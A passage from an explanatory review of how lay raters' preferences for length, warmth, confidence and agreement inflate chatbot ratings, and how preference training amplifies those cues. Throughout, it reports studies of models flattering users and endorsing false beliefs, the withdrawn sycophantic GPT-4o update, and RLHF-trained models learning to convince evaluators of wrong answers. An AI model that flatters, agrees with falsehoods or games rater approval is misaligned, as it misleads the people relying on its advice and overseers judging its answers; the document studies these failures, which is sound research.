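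Most of the lay raters noticed endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases where both experts found it, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). Each case is one of three forms of endorsement in one answer, so a single answer could contribute up to three. The lay raters were better at noticing soothing, catching 86% of the cases that both experts had marked. They rarely reported endorsement where both experts had found none.

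The experts often disagreed about endorsement. Their agreement was κ = 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The lay raters missed 12 cases that both experts marked, but because the experts agreed so little, other experts might have marked different cases.

The same participants rated how helpful each answer was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The default answers averaged 2.73, compared with 2.87 when GPT-5.6 played a friend and 2.78 when it played a therapist, and none of the differences were significant. Both roles had made the model more soothing, so this is another null result for warmth.

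The researchers had also decided in advance to treat the friend and the therapist as equally helpful if their ratings clearly differed by less than half a point. The difference was about 0.10 points, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27. This is stronger evidence of equal ratings than the lack of a significant difference in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

But equal averages don't show that raters are indifferent to endorsement. In the full set of answers, the friend agreed with the user's account only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Even if each such agreement raised an answer's helpfulness rating by a whole point, the averages would differ by only 0.13. (The gap may have been larger among the 90 rated answers, because the researchers deliberately included some with a lot of endorsement.) Agreement can also be appropriate, for example when someone else has treated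 the user badly.

### Models trained to sound warm

The experiments described so far measure how people respond to warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how making a model warmer changes its answers. They used five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. The rewrites used more empathy, informal language and validation. As a check, the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals. They then trained each model on the rewrites by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Unlike training on human preferences, this method didn't use ratings of the model's answers.

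The researchers measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". The models' warmth scores rose sharply over the first two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so the researchers used the versions from that point. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the original models.

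Each original model and its warm version then answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions as a user might ask them, for example replacing "a 15-year-old boy" with "my brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against marks given by humans.

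The warm models made more errors on all four sets. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were on average about 60% higher.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France.

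| Question | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.43 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.87 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.24 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it, but its plots show that the increase varied by model and by type of question, so the range most likely describes particular models under harder conditions. The largest average in the table, 12.1 points, is near the bottom of that range. The best single estimate for an ordinary question is 7.43 points.

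### Length, coldness and other explanations

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers tested whether warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training didn't seem to make them worse at everything.

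The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, so they may have left out something important. Longer answers did contain fewer errors, by 0.32 percentage points per 100 characters. At that rate, the missing 143 characters account for

1.43 × 0.32 = 0.46 percentage points,

which is close to what the researchers found. After they adjusted for length, the increase in errors fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

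The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

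In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers trained only two cold models, and the difference was significant in around 90% of conditions. The drop to 79% after they added GPT-4o suggests the difference was less consistent for that model. The cold style also differed from the warm one in ways other than warmth, such as directness, which alone might make a model more likely to correct a user.

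The researchers also tried telling the models to be warm instead of training them to be. Errors rose again, but by smaller and less consistent amounts. When users stated a false belief, the increase reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose two explanations. People often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to be kind, so a model that learned from human writing may associate warm language with not contradicting anyone. Or the models may have learned the association earlier, from raters who preferred warmth to correctness. The fine-tuning experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because all five models had already been through other training. Developers of commercial chatbots may use more sophisticated methods that avoid the problem.

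### Warmth as a sign of accuracy

The study didn't measure lay ratings, but its results bear on whether warmth is a valid cue to the quality of advice. Suppose an original model gets 80% of questions right and its warm version gets about 73% right. Warmth is then a valid cue to lower accuracy, so someone who takes it as a sign of good advice will choose the model that makes more mistakes.

This can also hide part of the rating inflation. Say raters add 0.3 points for warmth and 1 point for a correct answer. The warm model's average rating would then be higher by

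0.3 − 1 × 0.074 = 0.23 points,

so a researcher who only compared the averages would underestimate the inflation by about a quarter.

For someone who uses only one chatbot, warmth may be almost useless as a sign of accuracy, because if every answer is equally friendly, the tone can't show which ones are wrong. Across all the chatbots on the market, warmth could even correlate with accuracy, if newer models are both friendlier and more accurate than older ones.

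Warmth doesn't have to come with more errors. In Chi and colleagues' study, the therapist role made GPT-5.6 more soothing and less likely to endorse the user's view, although they didn't test whether its answers were factually correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, but haven't tested whether this would preserve accuracy.

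## How preference training amplifies the cues

Lay ratings also affect how chatbots write. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train models to produce the kind of answer people choose. If length or tone sways those choices even slightly, training can make the preferred length or tone much more common in a model's answers.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. If a lay rater compared the two answers about the four-day cold and picked the long one, the data would include the question, both answers and the rater's choice, but not whether the rater liked the advice, the length or the sympathy.

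Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single number, its reward. Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the probability of winning depends only on the difference between them. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time, one with a lead of 1 wins 73%, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

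In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a limit, this can produce strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

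where π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the two models differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a small β, the model can go a long way in search of reward.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a question and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. A larger N has a similar effect to a smaller β.

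### How a small tilt grows

For any question, the best possible solution to this trade-off has a simple form. The probability of each answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

An answer whose reward is 0.3 higher than another's wins about 57% of comparisons between them, which is odds of about 1.35 to 1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, which is 1.35 to the tenth power.

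Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same solution in theory, but needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for that solution gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. Developers can substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. DPO therefore amplifies a slight preference in those choices in the same way.

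To see what happens to a single cue, suppose that the reward is

r = aq + cx

where q is the quality that raters can recognise, x is the amount of the cue, and a and c are their weights. Suppose also that q and x are independent in the starting model's answers and that each follows a bell curve. If the cue has mean μ and standard deviation σ, training multiplies its bell curve by an exponential:

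exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) × exp(cx/β)

Completing the square shows that the result is another bell curve, equally wide, with its mean at

μ + cσ²/β

Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is length in hundreds of words and c is 0.3, so that an answer with 100 extra words wins 57% of comparisons between equally good answers. The starting model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 80. With β = 0.1, training raises the mean by 0.3 × 0.8² / 0.1 = 1.92 hundred words, from 200 words to 392. The share of answers longer than 200 words rises from 50% to 99%.

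The formula also implies that training can amplify a cue only if the cue already varies between responses. Almost everything a modern language model writes is grammatical, so training can do little to increase basic fluency, however much raters like it. Length, layout, certainty and sympathy vary more.

### When raters cannot see quality

Training improves quality too, as long as raters can recognise some of it. In this model, the average reward rises by a²σ_q²/β through better quality and by c²σ_x²/β through the cue, where σ_q and σ_x are the two standard deviations. The cue's share of the gain is therefore

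c²σ_x² / (a²σ_q² + c²σ_x²)

We measure quality in standard deviations, so σ_q = 1, and keep the same numbers for length. If an answer that is one standard deviation better wins 60% of comparisons (a = 0.4), length accounts for 26% of the gain in reward. If raters can barely see the difference and the better answer wins only 52% (a = 0.1), length accounts for 85%. The second case is more worrying for medical or legal advice, which lay raters often can't check.

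Mean length rises to 392 words in both cases because the formula for the cue doesn't include a. But developers may lower β in the second case until the model has moved as far from its starting point as in the first. They would then be applying the same amount of optimisation to a signal that contains less information about quality, and mean length would reach about 540 words.

People get tired of long texts, so the reward can't keep rising with length. Length is also often related to quality. If longer answers tend to be better, training makes answers longer even when raters ignore length itself. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove that length inflated the ratings.

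Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't assume bell curves. A behaviour becomes more common if it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is heavy, this depends on whether answers with the behaviour have a higher average reward than those without it. When the penalty is light, a few answers with extremely high rewards can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common, even if the average rewards would predict the opposite.

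The result also shows why the starting model matters. Suppose that an answer agreeing with a user's false belief wins 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers that don't. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11. A model that agreed 10% of the time would then agree 55% of the time, but one that agreed 0.1% of the time would reach only about 1%. A model that already states the facts reliably produces few agreeing answers for training to promote.

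### Length in three sets of preferences

The clearest experiments on length used small models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama-7B on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good and a deliberately poor reply, so no human chose between them.

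| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

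To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much training had raised the reward within each group. On the WebGPT dataset it had hardly risen, so the model had gained almost all its extra reward by writing longer answers.

The first two rows show amplification before optimisation begins. The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. The derivation above assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, but this one exaggerated their preference for length. Singhal and colleagues found that its predictions remained uncertain for most of the training pairs, and that the pairs it predicted confidently were mainly those where raters had preferred the longer answer.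 Length was apparently easier to learn than the other qualities the raters cared about.

The win rates in the last two rows come from comparisons with the starting model. A reward for length alone did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences, but the judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers. Training for length also changed the answers in other ways. On WebGPT, it produced answers of 118 tokens that won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave answers of 141 tokens that won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive.

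They also tripled the weight of the penalty. According to the formula, this should cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT, the increase fell from 130 tokens to 20, a larger drop than predicted. In the other two settings, the increase hardly changed. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length, but that doesn't explain the RLCD result, so the formula is at best a rough guide to real training.

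In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 conversational answers with a reward model and found that the reward rose strongly with length. The model was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful or harmless reply. Shen and colleagues regard the result as a bias, since length alone shouldn't make an answer helpful. But the longer answers may also have been more helpful, so the correlation doesn't establish a bias.

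### Reward models compared with people

If raters are biased towards a cue, a reward model trained on their ratings should share the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and reward model preferences for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

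On average, the reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and lowest for list formatting, at about 15%. Across the five features, responses with more of a feature tended to get higher rewards (average correlation +0.36) but slightly less human approval (−0.12).

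Agreement with the user was an exception, because the reward models picked the flattering version no more often than people did. But the commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Many developers now use such models in place of human raters, so this difference could matter more than the reward models' similarity to people.

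To find out why the reward models' preferences differ from people's, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary data, these features occur alongside others that people may value more; an answer full of technical terms, for example, may come from a better model.

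This is the omitted-variable problem from the rating equation. A reward model that can't detect whether a medical claim is true may reward length when raters were rewarding correctness, and optimisation will then favour length more than the raters did. Even if raters ignored length, the reward model would still favour it wherever longer answers were more often right. Training can therefore lead a chatbot to write long answers even when raters don't overrate them.

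The human judgements are limited because the rewritten answers exaggerated each feature, sometimes absurdly. One answer rewritten with jargon included the claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". People who dislike that sentence may still be impressed by a moderate amount of technical language.

### How confident answers win

Language models sounded too sure even in the early days of ChatGPT. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice exam questions. With a plain prompt, they almost never indicated how sure they were. Across a range of prompts, many of which asked for a degree of certainty, 20% of answers expressed confidence and 14% expressed doubt. Only 53% of the confident answers were right.

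The researchers then compared models at different stages of training and examined the preference data. They identified RLHF as an important cause of the overconfidence and reported that human annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Some of that bias may have been justified. In the exam experiment, only 32% of answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of confident ones, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would have had good reason to pick the confident answer. But if training on such choices makes nearly every answer confident, raters can no longer use confidence to tell good answers from bad ones.

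Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models more directly. They took answers from a standard set of preference pairs and gave each a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), which contained no information about correctness. When the same answer appeared with both scores, the reward models consistently rewarded the high-confidence version more, whether people had originally preferred or rejected that answer.

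Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. The scores varied before training but were mostly high afterward, with both PPO and DPO. In further experiments, ordinary PPO generally made models more accurate, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely and became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

A number such as "Confidence: 9" isn't quite the same as a confident tone. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference data rarely contain such numbers, so the reward models can hardly have learned directly from raters to score them highly. They may have generalised from assertive wording, which would fit Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's finding that raters missed more errors in assertive text. Leng and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this explanation.

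### Agreement with the user

The most studied habit is sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression on these features to predict which answer people had preferred.

A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same. A 6-point advantage means winning 56% of comparisons, the rate that took a model from 10% agreement to 55% in the example above. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. But GPT-4's descriptions may have missed some differences in quality, and part of the effect attributed to agreement could be due to those differences.

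Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

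The 95% figure reflects more than a liking for agreement. A bare correction is short and gives no reasons, and adding an explanation removes much of its disadvantage. The agreeing texts were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeing texts with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Unlike a user who asks about their own illness or dispute, they did not hold the mistaken belief, or at least had not stated it. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that raters who wrote the question themselves will favour agreement more because they share the user's misconceptions.

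Optimisation didn't always increase sycophancy. As Sharma and colleagues applied stronger selection to answers using the Claude 2 reward model, the language model repeated users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it repeated them more often, and its feedback on users' work became more biased towards what they wanted to hear. The reward model rewards many qualities, some of which, such as truthfulness, work against sycophancy.

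### More recent evidence on agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above a correction. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

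The researchers next used best-of-N sampling to test whether these differences predict behaviour. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory and explains how earlier results could be mixed, since the overall effect depends on the proportion of each kind of question. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

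Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question whether human raters have much preference for flattery. They argue that agreeing with the user is often right, as when a user says that antibiotics don't cure colds. They used a language model to judge how valid the user's claims were and how far each answer agreed with them in three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models on their own questions; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

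The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

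Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak and conclude that the data don't support a simple story in which people teach models to flatter them. Raters often rewarded agreement where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for invalid claims about morals and relationships. The preference in Chatbot Arena was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low (16.3 versus 7.8 points), but in HH-RLHF it was weaker at high stakes.

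The Chatbot Arena result weakly supports the suggestion that people favour agreement more when the question is their own. The support is weak because the three collections also differ in their questions, the models that answered and the instructions to raters.

"Weak" can also mislead here, because many pairs were ties. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The derivation shows how much a 57% preference can change a model. The win rates include cases where agreement was warranted, however, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data to test the effect.

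The researchers ran a training experiment with an AI judge in place of human raters. Another model wrote scoring rules for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and a second set of rules that favoured the opposite. The rules for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then used each set to train a small Llama model for 1,000 steps and tested how often it wrongly agreed with users.

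Models trained for the values wrongly agreed in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 at the end. The theory predicts this amplification, but the effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

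Chatbots from different developers vary far more than that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. This shows that a developer can build a chatbot that rarely agrees when it shouldn't, but not how much of the problem preference training caused, because the researchers didn't compare the models before and after that training.

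### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within days of releasing it. The updated model had flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the problem, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Shapira and colleagues cite this explanation as consistent with their theory.

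In May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is the closest case to lay people rating everyday advice, because the ratings came from ChatGPT's own users. In terms of the derivation, the new signal increased the weight of agreement in the reward and reduced that of correctness. But OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment separating their effects, so its account is only its best explanation of the failure. Its tests before release had missed the problem, although some testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

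### More convincing, no more correct

If training rewards whatever persuades raters, wrong answers could become harder to recognise. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks were correct. The model produced some of the answers before RLHF and some after.

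RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers as correct more often, by 24.1 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18.3 for programming. This resembles the case in which training raises the reward but hardly any of the gain comes from better answers.

Preference training raises the average lay rating, and with enough training, a high rating also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Answers with errors that raters catch lose comparisons, so training removes those errors but leaves the ones raters miss. People in this experiment had little time, however, and someone who can spend an evening checking legal advice may catch more.

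### What else shapes a chatbot's style

None of these experiments trained a model on lay people's choices between pieces of medical, legal or financial advice. The WebGPT raters compared answers to general questions, and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were paid to act as users. Many of the experiments also used small or old models. The theory should apply to advice because it doesn't depend on the subject, but its key quantities, a and c, probably vary by subject. Lay raters may recognise quality better in a recipe than in an answer about drug interactions.

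Researchers have studied length, confidence and agreement in preference data, reward models or trained models, and sometimes in all three. None of these studies tests warmth without agreement in a comparable way, and the supportive scoring rules in Bhattacharjee's experiment mixed the two. The studies cover fluency only through list formatting and jargon, and people and reward models largely agreed about lists.

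Preference training is also only one source of a chatbot's style. Developers write example answers in the style they want the chatbot to imitate. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm using examples alone. Even a one-line instruction can make a model friendlier. A chatbot's long, warm answers therefore don't by themselves show that lay raters' preferences produced them.

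Researchers could find out how much lay raters amplify these cues by training two copies of the same model on the same pairs of medical answers, one with lay people's choices and the other with physicians' choices. If the lay-trained copy gave longer, more certain or more agreeable answers than the other, but not more correct ones, researchers could attribute the difference to the lay choices.

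## Separating the cues from quality in ratings and training

Developers and researchers can try to remove the influence of length, tone and warmth while people rate answers, when analysts turn the ratings into scores, or when a model learns from them. Only a change to the rating task can affect what raters notice, because later corrections apply to choices raters have already made.

### Changing the rating task

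The simplest remedy is to show raters answers of about the same length, as Shekar and colleagues nearly did. This rules out length as the reason for a preference, but not readability or tone.

Matching can also produce unrepresentative pairs. In the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, most pairs of equal length would combine an unusually short chatbot answer with an unusually long physician's answer, so researchers could learn little from them about typical answers.

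Developers can balance a set of preference comparisons so that people chose the longer answer in half of them. In the HH-RLHF test data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, people preferred the longer answer 58% of the time. Dropping 16 of those 58 comparisons from every 100 would leave 42 of each kind, and length would no longer predict the choice. But people may have chosen some of the longer answers because they contained a necessary warning, and balancing would discard some of that information too.

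Raters can also score correctness and manner separately, which lets them reward a kind answer without calling it correct. Separate questions can reveal judgements that an overall score hides, as with the Dr Fox film. But they can't give raters knowledge they lack, and they don't prevent a halo effect, which still appeared when Nisbett and Wilson's students rated the teacher's looks separately.

Giving the two tasks to different people may work better. Specialists could judge correctness from a plain list of an answer's recommendations, which contains little tone to sway them, while lay raters judge whether the full answer is clear and kind. Developers would then have to decide how much each score counts, which the rater decides in an ordinary preference comparison.

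Raters who can check answers should be harder to mislead, like the students who received feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But letting raters check isn't enough. About a third of the participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues never opened an ordinary website, although correct answers earned a bonus. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a few minutes of checking didn't protect participants. Putting the relevant guideline or statute next to the answers might help more, although lay raters can misread those as well.

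If checking the answers makes each comparison take ten minutes instead of one, the same budget pays for a tenth as many comparisons. This can still be worthwhile, because extra comparisons average out raters' random mistakes but not most raters' preference for long answers.

Researchers could easily warn raters that long, confident or friendly answers tend to get too much credit, but the evidence on whether this would work is indirect and not very encouraging. People are often unaware of a halo effect, so a warned rater may not know how much to lower a score, and may overcorrect as Oppenheimer's readers did. Practice with feedback looks more promising, since it changed how Unkelbach's participants interpreted fluency. Raters could practise on pairs of answers in which the longer or warmer one is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and learn after each pair whether it was right. None of these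 experiments tested such training on ratings of advice.

### A length term in the ranking

Analysts can also leave the ratings as they are and estimate how much the cues contributed. The best-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers to their own question. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They add terms for style to the formula:

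log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature sways votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the total:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02).

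An invented example shows what the length term does. Models A and B meet in 1,000 battles and A wins 600, a raw win rate of 60%. In half the battles the two answers are equally long, and A wins 55% of these. In the other half A writes 300 words and B writes 200, so z is 0.2, and A wins 65%. The two halves give two equations:

β_A − β_B = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

β_A − β_B + 0.2γ = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

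The length coefficient γ is therefore about 2.1, and A's win rate after style control is 55%. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. An analyst can work this out only because the difference in length varies from battle to battle. If A had written 300 words and B 200 in every battle between them, the analyst could not use these votes to separate the effect of A's strength from that of its length.

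Style control noticeably changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features.

The method had a precedent in length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced earlier in 2024. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge whether a model's answers are better than a set of reference answers. The length-controlled version estimates how often the model's answers would win if both sets were equally long. It corrects for the judge model's bias toward long answers rather than that of lay raters, but researchers still use it to test methods meant to correct for human preferences.

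### Formatting and waiting time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, whose users compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary conversation. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call a tie. The company controls for length, formatting and loading time. The table shows how each control changed the ranks of some models.

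| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and lost the most when Scale AI controlled for length. Scale AI attributes part of their original standing to a bias for longer responses, though the extra text may also have been useful. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and it gained when Scale AI controlled for formatting.

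Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associate a slow answer with careful thought. If that explanation is right, a cue outside the text can affect ratings. But models that think for longer before answering are also slower, and the thinking versions of Claude beat the others on harder questions. Controlling for loading time therefore removes some of the credit that the thinking models had earned.

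Most of these votes were not about professional advice. The users were also unrepresentative of lay people in general, since 88.6% had a college degree, though that doesn't make them experts on what they asked about.

### Tone as a regression term

The regression can include tone in the same way, if tone can be measured. In an April 2025 post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena added the number of emojis and a label for tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". It was instructed to ignore the subject and the user's mood.

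Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression left out formatting.

Adding these terms lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. The leaderboard's operators described the Maverick version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A correction for tone should lower the score of a model that gets its votes by being cheerful. Maverick's drop doesn't prove that it got its votes this way, because cheerful answers may also have been better in ways the regression didn't measure, as Arena acknowledges.

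The five labels only partly capture warmth. "Positive" means friendly and supportive but also slightly cheerful, and "very positive" means excited and enthusiastic. "I'm so sorry, four days of this is miserable" is warm without being cheerful, so it isn't obvious which label it should get. If the labels are partly wrong, the regression will generally remove only part of the effect, as it does with noisy expert scores.

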